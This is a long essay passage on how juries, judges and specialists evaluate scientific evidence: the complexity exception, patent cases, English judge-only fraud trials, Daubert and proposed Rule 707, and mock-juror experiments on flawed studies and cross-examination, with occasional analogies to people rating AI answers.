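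A single task often includes some questions that raters can judge and others that they can't. A patient comparing two medical answers may be able to tell which explains a treatment more clearly, but not which recommends the right dose. An overall preference for one answer mixes the two judgments, much as a jury's general verdict does not show which testimony the jury accepted. Asking raters separately about the parts they can judge would preserve that information, although someone or something else would still have to check the dose. Irving and colleagues propose debate as an attempt to reduce the technical part to a narrower claim that a lay judge can decide.

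## The view that technical questions should go to judges or specialists

Lempert's defense of jurors covers cases where a fair verdict does not depend on mastering the science. Hand worried about cases where it does, and proposed that someone else decide the technical question. In American civil cases, the Seventh Amendment to the Constitution is an obstacle to this because it preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". Judges usually apply it by asking whether, in England in 1791, a similar claim would have gone to a jury or to a court of equity, where a judge decided alone.

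### The complexity exception

The argument that some civil cases are too complex for a jury began with footnote 10 of Ross v. Bernhard (1970), in which the Supreme Court upheld the right to a jury of shareholders who had sued on behalf of their company. The footnote listed three things that determine whether the right applies: historical custom, the remedy sought and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The Court did not explain the third, and defendants in very large cases soon relied on it.

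Two federal appeals courts then reached opposite results. In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation arose from the collapse of a real estate company. The trial judge expected a two-year trial with about 100,000 pages of documents and denied the parties a jury. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reversed in 1979. It doubted that the Supreme Court would have made such a large change in a footnote, and it did not see how judges could draw a workable line between complex cases and ordinary ones. It also rejected the premise "that a single judge is brighter than the jurors collectively functioning together".

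In re Japanese Electronic Products concerned a claim by American television makers that Japanese competitors had conspired for decades to drive them out of business. In 1980 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, agreed that the footnote could not support an exception, but found one in the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The court reasoned that a party is entitled to a decision by someone who can understand the evidence and the legal rules, and that this right outweighs the right to a jury when a jury cannot understand them. Trial judges were to consider the size of the case, the difficulty of its concepts and whether the issues could be separated.

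The Third Circuit also explained why a judge might be able to handle a case that a jury could not. A judge has experience with complicated business disputes, can reread the transcript and can reopen the trial to hear more evidence. The judge must also write down findings of fact, which an appeals court can check. Most of these advantages come from working conditions, and a court could give some of them to jurors. AI developers could likewise give raters more time and the source documents, and require them to explain their ratings.

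No jury heard the television case. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the alleged conspiracy made so little economic sense that the plaintiffs needed stronger evidence to get a trial, and the lower courts then ended the case. Judges can therefore keep a complex dispute from a jury without a complexity exception if they find that the evidence could not support a verdict.

The Supreme Court has never adopted the exception. In Granfinanciera v. Nordberg (1989), it read the phrase in footnote 10 as referring to the separate question of whether Congress may assign a type of dispute to an agency or a specialized court. The Third Circuit's ruling has had little effect, even within that circuit.

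### Patents

Patent law has moved more technical questions away from juries than the complexity exception did. Herbert Markman held a patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner, and a jury found that a competitor had infringed it. The trial judge overrode the verdict because the competitor's system did not track "inventory" as the judge understood the word. In Markman v. Westview Instruments (1996), the Supreme Court unanimously held that judges should interpret a patent's claims, the sentences that define what the patent covers. The Court wanted a patent to mean the same thing everywhere, and it thought judges interpret documents better than jurors "unburdened by training in exegesis".

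Interpreting a patent on a drug or a circuit takes more than skill in reading. Kimberly Moore, a law professor who later became chief judge of the appeals court for patents, reported in *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (2001) that trial judges had misinterpreted the patent claims in 33% of the cases appealed to that court. The figure overstates their general error rate because parties appeal the doubtful rulings, and it assumes the appeals court was always right. But David Schwartz, in *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2008), found no evidence that judges who had interpreted more patents did better on appeal, which suggests that experience on the bench did not make them specialists.

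Congress went further in 2011, when it let challengers dispute the validity of an issued patent before a board of the Patent Office, whose members must have "competent legal knowledge and scientific ability". A company that lost its patent this way argued that only a court, with a jury, could take it away. In Oil States v. Greene's Energy (2018), the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because a patent is a privilege that the government grants and may reconsider. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the board was a better judge of engineering. Congress cannot move every dispute from the courts to an agency. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Court held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when the agency seeks civil penalties.

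### Judge-only fraud trials in England

In England the same debate has centered on criminal fraud. A peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Trial by Jury* described fraud trials as very long, very expensive and often hard for juries, and traced the proposal to remove juries to Lord Roskill. Roskill's committee recommended in 1986 that a judge and two lay members with relevant expertise decide complex fraud cases. Parliament instead passed a provision for trial by judge alone in 2003. It never came into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2012.

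Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts revived the idea. According to JUSTICE, a legal reform charity that strongly opposes restricting jury trials, he recommended judge-only trials for certain serious and complex cases, such as complex fraud. The government included this in a bill that would also have let judges sit alone in many less serious cases. In October 2026 it dropped the wider plan and kept the fraud provision. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) says the change will free jurors from "the personal and financial burdens created by complex, months-long trials".

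The government justified replacing juries in fraud trials by the burden that long trials place on jurors, and did not argue that judges reach better verdicts. In *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?* (2026), the lawyer Chloe-Jane Belton also sets comprehension aside, writing that the key question is whether replacing juries will meaningfully reduce delays. If Parliament passes the provision, it will test whether trials get shorter, but nobody will be able to tell from the verdicts alone whether judges understood the accounts better than jurors would have.

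The bill also shows how hard it is to define a complex case, a problem that had troubled the Ninth Circuit. Its drafters defined one by a list of offenses. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026), an opposition spokesman, Kieran Mullan, objected in committee that a trial would qualify even if only one of the charges was on the list, and proposed requiring all of them to be.

In early December the bill still needed a third reading in the House of Lords and royal assent to become law. UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) lists the bill's third reading in the House of Commons on October 13 and its report stage in the Lords on December 1.

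### Whether trial judges judge science better than jurors

Moving a technical question from jurors to a trial judge helps only if the judge is better at answering it, and Sally Clark's case is a reason to doubt that. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) describes her trial in England for murdering her two infant sons, who she believed had died of sudden infant death syndrome. A prominent pediatrician, Sir Roy Meadow, told the jury that the odds of two such deaths in one household were 1 in 73 million. He had squared the odds of one such death, 1 in 8,543.

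The multiplication is valid only if the deaths are independent, meaning that the first does not make the second more likely. A family's shared genes and surroundings could easily make a second death more likely. If one death made another ten times more likely, the odds would be about 1 in 7.3 million. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent, because mothers also very rarely murder two infants, and the jury needed to compare the two explanations.

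The jury convicted Clark. According to Sevier, nobody caught the independence error at first, including the lawyers, the trial judge and several appeal judges. Like the jurors, these trained lawyers were laypeople in statistics. Clark spent more than three years in prison before a later appeal succeeded, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to a natural death.

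American law has relied on trial judges to screen scientific evidence since Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Many courts had previously asked only whether an expert's method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability themselves, and suggested they consider whether the method could be tested and had been, whether it had gone through peer review, its error rate and general acceptance. Chief Justice Rehnquist worried that judges would have to become "amateur scientists".

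Under the test now in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the expert's knowledge must help the jury, the testimony must rest on enough facts, the method must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method to the case. Some judges had left it to juries to decide whether the facts were sufficient and the method was reliably applied, so a 2023 amendment states that the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all the requirements. The amendment calls for stricter screening but doesn't help judges recognize a flawed study.

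That ability matters more than strictness. Suppose that 70 of every 100 studies offered in court are sound and 30 are flawed. A judge who admits half of each kind lets in 35 sound studies and 15 flawed ones, so jurors hear less science, but 30% of what they hear is still flawed. In general, if a judge admits a fraction a of sound studies and a fraction b of flawed ones, and a fraction s of the studies offered are sound, then the sound share of what jurors hear is

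sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

When a equals b, this is just s. Screening of that kind is blanket skepticism applied before the trial.

In 2000, the psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked 144 Florida trial judges whether they would admit a psychological study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a valid study, and others read about one with a missing control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or a researcher whose expectations could have influenced the participants. The researchers also varied whether the study had been published in a peer-reviewed journal. Kovera reports that the judges were equally likely to admit the valid and the flawed research.

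This study found no difference, but it was small. If the researchers divided the judges evenly, about 36 read the valid version, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The judges also worked from written summaries, without the briefs and hearings in which lawyers would normally attack the evidence. But lawyers' help is limited by their own ability to spot flaws. In 2002 Kovera, Russano and McAuliff found that attorneys were similarly unable to identify flawed research, and a lawyer who does not notice a missing control group will not point it out to the judge.

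Later research is consistent with these results. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges about the Daubert criteria. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, or of error rates. The judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which depend on the judgment of other scientists. In 2019 Chorn and Kovera varied a psychological test behind an expert's testimony, changing its reliability (whether it gives consistent results) and its validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). Neither influenced the decisions of judges, attorneys or mock jurors.

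Judges sometimes exclude bad testimony for good reasons that may not be scientific. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a blowout on a manufacturing defect, although the tire was badly worn and had poorly repaired punctures. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, uses the case to argue that judges' common sense easily displaces the scientific criteria, as Diamond and Lempert (2018) summarize in *Science & the Legal System*. Common sense is probably sound on old tires but less helpful with a cancer study, and judges' political views may color it. Diamond and Lempert describe a Texas law requiring abortion doctors to have hospital admitting privileges. A district court found that the medical evidence contradicted the legislature's claim that the requirement protected women, but an appeals court reversed because it thought judges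 should defer to the legislature. By the time the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2016, about half of Texas's abortion providers had closed for good.

This evidence shows that legal training does not help much with judging scientific evidence, and that in most real trials the judge would have reached the jury's verdict anyway. It does not show that jurors judge science better than judges do. Judges also keep some procedural advantages. They can order further briefing, and a federal judge who does not understand the technical evidence can appoint an expert.

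### Machine-generated evidence and proposed Rule 707

Gatekeeping under Rule 702 assumes a witness, but a party could offer a program's output with no expert to vouch for it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats federal rule-makers' example of an AI diagnostic report concluding that a physician had missed a diagnosis. Law360 mentions a digital analysis of whether two works are similar enough to matter in a copyright case. With no witness to cross-examine, jurors who receive such a report are in nearly the same position as people rating an AI's answer.

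The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The draft exempts "basic scientific instruments". The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and accepted comments until February 2026.

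The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. One commenter, in the packet for U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), objected that each reader would have to work out how requirements written for human experts apply to models and algorithms. The commenter urged the committee to write standards for machines directly.

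Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is on hold. The advisory committee reviewed the draft on May 7, 2026 (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026), and decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to gather more views at a small conference in the fall, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

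If the committee revives Rule 707, trial judges will have to assess the reliability of software, and the experiments give little reason to expect them to do this well unaided. They would have the advantage of being able to insist on a track record, since a developer can run a diagnostic program on thousands of past cases with known outcomes. The results would be weak evidence of how the program handles questions unlike those in the test.

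### What specialists add and what they cost

Specialists can find flaws that judges miss. In the 2002 research by Kovera and colleagues, experts asked to testify against someone with flawed research identified the flaws. This supports Hand's belief that specialists have this ability and that courts use it in the wrong role. However, these experts had a reason to look for mistakes. A specialist acting as a neutral judge may not look as hard, so the finding supports hiring an opposing expert about as much as it supports replacing the jury with specialists.

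AI developers follow Hand's advice when they pay physicians to rate medical answers or programmers to rate code. Using specialists should widen the gap between the approval of right and wrong answers as long as they know more than the system does. Once they no longer do, they become lay judges, though better informed than most, and there are no people with more expertise to turn to.

English judges could once summon special juries, a compromise between ordinary jurors and specialists. In the eighteenth century, Lord Mansfield used juries of merchants to settle commercial disputes. These jurors knew the customs of the trade, but they also had an interest in how the law treated merchants. Parliament abolished most special juries in 1949. Delaware still allows them in complex civil cases, but a 1968 law requires American federal courts to draw juries from a fair cross section of the community.

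Specialist courts are open to the same suspicion. Congress created the Commerce Court in 1910 to hear appeals against the federal railroad regulator, and abolished it three years later after critics accused it of favoring the railroads. The Senate removed one of its judges, Robert Archbald, for improper business dealings with companies that had cases before him. Such crude corruption is rare, but a court that sees only one industry can come to favor one side without it. After Congress gave most patent appeals to a single court in 1982, that court upheld 90% of the rulings that a patent was valid and infringed. Earlier appeals courts had upheld 62%, according to the economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner in *Innovation and Its Discontents* (2004). An outsider can't easily tell whether the new court was biased toward patents or corrected a bias against them, which is the same problem Hand described.

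The Patent Office's board has had the opposite reputation, and its critics say it cancels patents too readily. It applies a lower standard of proof than a court does, so the two could reach different decisions without either being biased. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the office's director, a political appointee, has been able to overturn the board's decisions, which makes the board more accountable to elected officials but less independent.

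Specialists in a field also tend to share its mistakes. For decades, forensic dentists testified that they could match a bite mark to one person's teeth, and in 2009 the National Academy of Sciences found no good scientific basis for such claims. A panel of forensic dentists would have been the wrong body to discover this, and by Goldman's calculation, adding members who had learned the same error would not have helped. In the Clark case, a panel of pediatricians might have accepted Meadow's figure, which the Royal Statistical Society publicly criticized in 2001. Whoever assigns a question to specialists must first decide which specialty it belongs to, and that decision may itself need expertise.

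Proposals for science courts combined specialist judges with a contest between opposing sides. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed one in 1967 for policy disputes with a scientific component. Scientists would argue each side before a panel of scientists from neighboring fields, who would rule only on the facts and leave the policy to politicians. A presidential advisory group recommended a trial run in 1976, but the government never set up such a court. Later proposals would also have sent complex lawsuits to science courts, where scientifically trained people would decide cases using testimony from specially vetted experts.

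Sevier blames the failure of these proposals on their design. He argues that public support for a court depends on whether people believe it applies the right law to the true facts (decisional accuracy) and gives people a voice in the proceedings (procedural legitimacy). Earlier plans may have pursued accuracy at the expense of voice. He designed a science court that combines adversarial features, where the parties present the case, with inquisitorial ones, where the court leads the inquiry. In his experiments, people playing the role of litigants significantly preferred it to other proposals for dealing with scientific evidence, and expected it to be more accurate and more legitimate.

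The experiments measured perceptions, so they cannot show whether the redesigned court would get the science right. People can also be content with a process that misleads them. But having a say matters for more than public relations when a technical question is mixed with others, as in the Arizona jurors' questions about reasonable care. A panel of toxicologists could say how much a chemical raises the risk of cancer, but workers have as much standing as the toxicologists to judge how much risk a company may impose on them.

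## Whether jurors notice flaws in scientific studies

When an expert brings a study to court, a jury, a trial judge and a panel of toxicologists all need to be able to notice if the study is bad. Psychologists have tested mock jurors on this the way Kovera and McAuliff tested trial judges, by planting a flaw in some versions of an expert's study. Each juror reads one version without being told of any flaw.

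### Three planted flaws

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez published an experiment of this kind online in 2008. They presented 248 jury-eligible adults with a lawsuit about sexual harassment at work, in which the plaintiff's expert had studied whether sexualized advertisements change how men behave toward women. In the sound version of the study, the expert randomly assigned men to watch either sexualized or ordinary advertisements. A woman then interviewed each man without knowing which kind he had seen.

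One flawed version of the study had no control group. Every man watched sexualized advertisements, so nobody could tell whether the men who behaved badly would have done so after watching ordinary ones.

Another version had a confound. One woman interviewed all the men who had seen sexualized advertisements, and a different woman interviewed all the others. If the first group behaved worse, the cause could have been the advertisements or the interviewer.

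In the last version, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, which allowed for experimenter bias. If she expected a man to behave badly, she might treat him more coldly or read more into an ambiguous remark.

Only the missing control group lowered people's ratings of the evidence and of the expert. None of the flaws changed their verdicts.

### The same flaws in a criminal case

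In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) planted the same flaws in a different trial. Their 223 participants, from southern California, read a 16-page summary of a case in which a 10-year-old girl accused her stepfather of making her touch him. A psychologist testified for the defense that misleading questions can distort children's memories. In the psychologist's study, a medical student gave 200 children a checkup, and a research assistant posing as a nurse later asked half of them neutral questions about it and the other half suggestive ones.

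In the version without a control group, she asked every child suggestive questions. In the confounded version, the neutral questions covered only what the medical student did, and the suggestive ones covered only side details such as the appearance of the room, which children may simply remember less well. In the version with experimenter bias, the assistant knew what the study was supposed to find.

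| Version of the study | Mean rating of the evidence (1–7) | Recalled the planted detail | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.85 | | 65% |
| No control group | 3.77 | 93% | 73% |
| Confound | 4.28 | 86% | 55% |
| Experimenter bias | 4.32 | 90% | 67% |

Again, only the missing control group lowered the ratings by a statistically significant amount, and the verdicts did not differ reliably. People rated the child's credibility and the police interview about the same regardless of the study's flaws, as they should have, since neither had changed.

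Most people remembered the relevant detail when asked, so inattention does not explain the weak reaction to the other flaws. The recall questions offered only two options, so if 14% answered wrongly about the confound, perhaps 28% were guessing. That leaves about seven in ten who knew that the two groups had answered questions about different things, but many of them apparently did not see why it mattered.

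However, the results do not show that jurors fail to notice confounds. The confound and the experimenter bias lowered the average rating by 0.57 and 0.53 points, about half as much as the missing control group did. Fewer than 60 people read each version, and the published figures imply that a drop had to reach roughly 0.65 points to be statistically significant. The ratings for the three flawed versions also did not differ significantly from one another. McAuliff and Duckworth calculate that they had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they could have missed a small one. Since the 2008 experiment found the same pattern, jurors' unaided reaction to these flaws is probably weak, though possibly not zero.

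### Who notices, and when

People do not always notice even a missing control group. In another 2008 experiment, Levett and Kovera used a similar written child abuse case, and people rated the sound study higher only when an opposing expert had discussed the method, and then only marginally. McAuliff and Duckworth could not explain why their own participants did better. The two experiments differed in the details of the case, the witnesses and the questions that measured quality.

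McAuliff and Kovera found in 2008 that whether jurors noticed a missing control group depended on the juror. They tested people who had reported for jury duty and measured their *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the expert's study had a control group, jurors who scored in the upper half rated it more favorably and were more likely to find for the plaintiff who had called the expert.

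People also look harder for flaws in studies whose conclusions they dislike. Hans describes an early experiment in which people read detailed accounts of two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. Supporters of the death penalty found the first study more convincing, and opponents found the second more convincing. Reading both pushed the two sides further apart. In later research, law students and state court judges also rated social science more highly when its results matched their views on the death penalty. A juror who favors one party may therefore catch a missing control group in the other party's study and overlook the same flaw in the study they want to believe.

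If jurors who cannot judge a method fall back on surface cues, they should trust a study more when a peer-reviewed journal has published it. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert found this effect in a 1999 experiment, but McAuliff and Kovera did not find it in 2008. McAuliff and Duckworth expected publication to raise ratings of a study with a confound or experimenter bias, but it had no reliable effect on ratings of any version of the study.

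Publication affected only how guilty people thought the defendant was, and only when the study had no control group. His average guilt rating was 6.13 out of 7 when the flawed study was published and 4.81 when it was not, so publication seems to have hurt the side that called the expert. McAuliff and Duckworth doubt that this effect is robust, since it appeared on only one of four measures. They also note that the unpublished study was described as just completed, which some readers may have taken to mean it was more up to date. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that people who miss a flaw will rely on a journal's reputation instead.

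### Why a missing control group is easier to notice

McAuliff and Duckworth suggest that confounds and experimenter bias are harder to understand without training in research methods. Comparing a confound with a missing control group supports this. To notice that a control group is missing, a juror only needs to ask "compared with what?", which people already ask about diets and cold remedies. A confounded study looks complete because it has two groups and the expert reports a difference between them. To notice the confound, the juror has to connect two facts, such as which interviewer met which men, and then think of a rival explanation that nobody in the courtroom has mentioned.

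Jurors also need some knowledge of psychology to notice experimenter bias. Someone who does not know that expectations can shape an interview may think that an assistant who understands the study's purpose is better prepared to conduct one.

The flaws also differ in how much they weaken a study. Without a control group, the advertising study provides almost no evidence about the effect of the advertisements. A change of interviewer might matter a lot or very little, and an interviewer who knows the hypothesis may not influence the answers much if she sticks to a script. Jurors who reduced their trust by half as much for these flaws could have been about right. Checking this would require comparing their ratings with a benchmark, such as ratings of the same versions by specialists in research methods.

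People rating AI outputs probably also notice missing parts more easily than parts that don't fit together. It takes less work to see that an answer cites no source than to see that a cited source measured something slightly different from what the answer claims.

### Seeing a flaw without changing the verdict

In the 2008 and 2010 experiments, people who thought less of the study without a control group reached much the same verdicts as people who read the sound study. Jurors who notice a flaw but don't act on it need a different remedy from jurors who miss it, since teaching jurors to recognize confounds will not improve verdicts if their doubts don't affect their decisions.

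Denne, Stolzenberg and Neal found the same gap in *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* (2021), which varied the basis of an expert's opinion. In the cases participants read, a child had accused a man of sexual abuse and then withdrawn the accusation, and an expert explained that children sometimes withdraw true accusations. In one version, the expert cited published research on how often this happens. In another, the expert relied on Child Sexual Abuse Accommodation Syndrome, a 1983 theory about the stages in which children disclose abuse, which courts in Kentucky and New Jersey have rejected as evidence. In the third, the expert described making a mental list of signs and going with intuition. The larger of the two experiments had 966 participants, each of whom read one version.

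| Basis of the expert's opinion | Mean rating of its strength (1–7) | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | 4.99 | 65% |
| Syndrome | 4.15 | 63% |
| Clinical intuition | 3.59 | 57% |

People ranked the three kinds of testimony in the right order. They rated published research 0.84 points higher than the syndrome, but it raised convictions by only 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. Convictions differed significantly only between published research and intuition. These were relatively attentive readers, because the researchers had excluded 237 people, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

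Treating the syndrome and the research alike may have been reasonable. All of the experts reached the same conclusion, and Denne and colleagues note that later research has supported many of the syndrome's original claims. A juror could reasonably consider the syndrome poor science and still believe that children sometimes withdraw true accusations.

The rest of a case may also distract people from the quality of the evidence. Denne and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Smith and two coauthors in which people could tell strong forensic evidence from weak when they saw it alone, but were worse at this when it came as part of a case.

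In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sample size, which is much easier to see than a confound. Participants read several short criminal cases in which the defense cited a memory study of either about 10 or about 1,000 people. Some versions also said the study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had recorded their plan in advance, or presented it as a replication or as a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies. Participants rated their confidence in the research and the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales. There were two samples of lay people and two of people with doctorates, with about 90 in each.

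Lay people rated the large studies 16 points higher in one sample and 10 points higher in the other. People with doctorates rated them 27 and 23 points higher. Lay people gave preregistered and other studies the same average rating, although they had just passed a test on what preregistration meant. Only people with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than single studies.

Sample size did not reliably change guilt ratings in any of the four samples. The two samples of lay people provided evidence that it had no effect, since the data were about 9 and 12 times as likely if it had none as if it had one. People who trusted the research more were no more inclined to think the suspect innocent.

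Other studies have also found that people can recognize weak science without changing their decisions. Wiechert and colleagues report that the attorneys in Chorn and Kovera's experiment rated an expert's science lower when the test was unreliable, but made the same decisions. They also cite research by LaBat and colleagues in which an intervention made jurors more sensitive to the quality of forensic testimony but did not change their verdicts.

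The same gap could appear in AI training, because a rater's overall preference is more like a verdict than a rating of the evidence. A rater may think an answer is poorly supported and still prefer it because its conclusion sounds right.

These experiments may exaggerate the gap, though. Wiechert and colleagues did not test a version of their cases without a study, so they cannot show that the research influenced guilt ratings. If it did not, its sample size could not have affected them. McAuliff and Duckworth did not test a version without the expert either. General findings about memory are also weak evidence of whether a particular witness is mistaken, and Wiechert and colleagues' participants had no other evidence to weigh those findings against.

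A guilty or not-guilty vote can also fail to show that jurors noticed a flaw, because doubt about one study changes a juror's vote only if the juror was already nearly undecided. In the 2010 experiment, the conviction rate was 8 percentage points higher when the defense's study had no control group, which is the direction one would expect if jurors had discounted the study. A researcher would need more than 500 people reading each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

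## Whether cross-examination or an opposing expert exposes a bad argument

In most of the experiments with planted flaws, nobody told the jurors what was wrong with the study. At trial, the other side is supposed to point out such flaws. The Supreme Court relied on this in Daubert when it accepted that judges would sometimes let weak science through. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) quotes the Court's remedies for evidence that is "shaky but admissible": vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction on the burden of proof. The instruction tells jurors how sure they must be but doesn't help them decide which study to believe, so they must rely mainly on the other two for that. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for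 the discovery of truth", and Supreme Court justices have repeated the phrase in several opinions.

The best argument that cross-examination or an opposing expert exposes bad arguments is that recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one. An opponent with training and a motive can look for confounds, and jurors then only have to judge whether the objection is good and whether the first expert can answer it. The worst mistake in Lempert's asbestos trial concerned a point that the defense never contested. The burden of proof also means that jurors don't have to settle the science, only follow the dispute.

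If this is right, opposition should make jurors more sensitive to the quality of the science, not just more skeptical. Many experiments cannot test this because they vary either the opposition or the quality of the science, but not both.

### What lawyers ask

Cross-examination can expose a bad study only if the lawyer sees what is wrong with it. In the 2002 study by Kovera, Russano and McAuliff, employment lawyers read about the same kinds of flawed research that judges had read about. Austin reports that 95% said they would try to have the testimony excluded, whether or not the study was sound, mostly because they always do this with an opponent's expert. Only 5% of those who would object gave the study's validity as a reason, and only half of that 5% named the right flaw. Kovera's Association for Psychological Science article *Making Science Clear in Court* reports that the lawyers planned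 to question the internal validity of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

Austin asked 95 attorneys to write questions for an expert who relied on an intelligence test. This research appears to be part of what Chorn and Kovera published in 2019. The attorneys thought less of an unreliable test, but they did not write questions that would have revealed the problem to a jury. Some wrote questions about experimenter bias when it was present, although they had not rated the biased research lower.

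Lawyers may avoid challenging an expert's science for tactical reasons. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) reports that trial advice often warns attorneys not to challenge an expert's research unless they understand it as well as the expert does, and teaches them to attack the expert's credentials and fees instead. In most experiments on cross-examination, by contrast, the researchers write the questions and know exactly where the flaw is, so the results show roughly the most that cross-examination could help jurors.

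### What cross-examination teaches jurors

Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), in *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, had students act as jurors in a lawsuit over a hostile work environment. The plaintiff's expert described an experiment with either good or poor construct validity (whether it measured what it claimed to). Half the students heard a cross-examination about surface matters such as the expert's qualifications, and half heard one that explained the problems with the research methods. Hearing the problems explained did not help students tell the good experiment from the poor one. They relied on cues such as who had been studied, and found the expert less persuasive when she had studied undergraduates rather than workers.

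Cross-examination worked better in a later experiment by Austin and Kovera, published in 2015, which made the scientific questioning longer and more thorough. An expert on eyewitness memory presented research that either had a control group or lacked one. Students who heard the scientific cross-examination rated the research as more valid when it had a control group. Students who heard an attack on the expert's credentials gave both versions high ratings. Austin also says that students partly noticed the missing control group without help, so the scientific questions seem to have strengthened a reaction they already had.

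Austin then tried the method on the intelligence test. Mock jurors watched a video of a civil trial in which either an attorney or the judge asked the informed questions. Neither version helped jurors recognize an unreliable test or one compromised by experimenter bias.

Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. Cross-examination may therefore work by reminding jurors of a principle they know and showing them where it applies. Few jurors know anything about construct validity or test reliability, which psychology students usually need a semester to learn, and a lawyer's questions to a hostile witness are a poor way to teach new concepts.

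Attacks on the expert as a person are easier to make, and they can damage good experts as much as bad ones. In a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders, which Austin describes, students read an account of a rape trial in which the cross-examiner opened with a question that cast doubt on either the victim or a psychological expert. The expert lost credibility whether he admitted the accusation or denied it, and even when the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The victim's credibility did not change. Austin suggests that jurors felt able to judge the victim's testimony directly but relied on surface cues to judge the expert's.

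Studies conflict on whether cross-examining forensic experts changes jurors' judgments. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019), jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible after he was questioned about his subjective judgment and his exposure to potentially biasing information. But in *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020), cross-examining an examiner who linked a bullet to a gun did not change verdicts. Guilty verdicts fell only when the examiner made the much weaker claim that he could not exclude the defendant's gun.

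Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter (2025), in *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence*, asked 114 people how certain they were about statements by a firearms examiner. Cross-examination that cited criticism of the field made them less certain, and their certainty did not recover when the examiner's side replied that courts routinely admit such evidence. They may have been right to stay less certain, since routine admission is not evidence of accuracy. But none of the three experiments compared a sound firearms examination with an unsound one, so they cannot show whether cross-examination helped jurors tell good evidence from bad or only made them more doubtful.

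In one older experiment, Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979) knew which eyewitnesses had identified the right person, and cross-examined them with leading or non-leading questions. According to Austin, leading questions made mock jurors believe accurate witnesses more and inaccurate ones less, which is sensitivity in the strict sense. The same jurors were less confident that they could tell the two apart. The result may not apply to experts, because a practiced expert with a bad study may not give vague or hesitant answers under pressure as a mistaken eyewitness might.

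### When two experts disagree

An opposing expert avoids some of these problems. The expert can explain a flaw at length, in plain words, without needing the cooperation of the witness who made it. Levett and Kovera's 2008 experiment tested whether this helps. Mock jurors read a child sexual abuse case in which the defense called an expert on children's memory. Depending on the version, the defense expert's study was sound, lacked a control group or had a confound. Some jurors heard no expert for the prosecution, some heard one who disagreed without discussing the study's methods, and some heard one who explained the flaws in those methods.

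Jurors convicted more often whenever the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed the defense study's methods and whether or not that study was flawed. This blanket skepticism hurt defendants whose experts had done careful research as much as those whose experts had not.

According to Kovera's article, this happened because the second expert made jurors question whether scientists generally accepted the first expert's research, and they then doubted both experts. By Goldman's reasoning about agreement, this is a sensible inference for someone who cannot follow the details. But jurors who heard one expert on each side may have concluded that the field was split, even though each party would have produced an expert whatever the field thought.

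Cutler and Penrod (1995) found the same pattern with eyewitness evidence, according to Austin. They varied whether a witness had seen a crime under good or bad conditions. A single memory expert made jurors more sensitive to the difference. When a second expert pointed out the limits of the first one's research, jurors became more skeptical of the identification and less sensitive to the conditions. Devenport and Cutler (2004) found that an opposing expert lowered both the first expert's credibility and people's opinion of psychology as a science.

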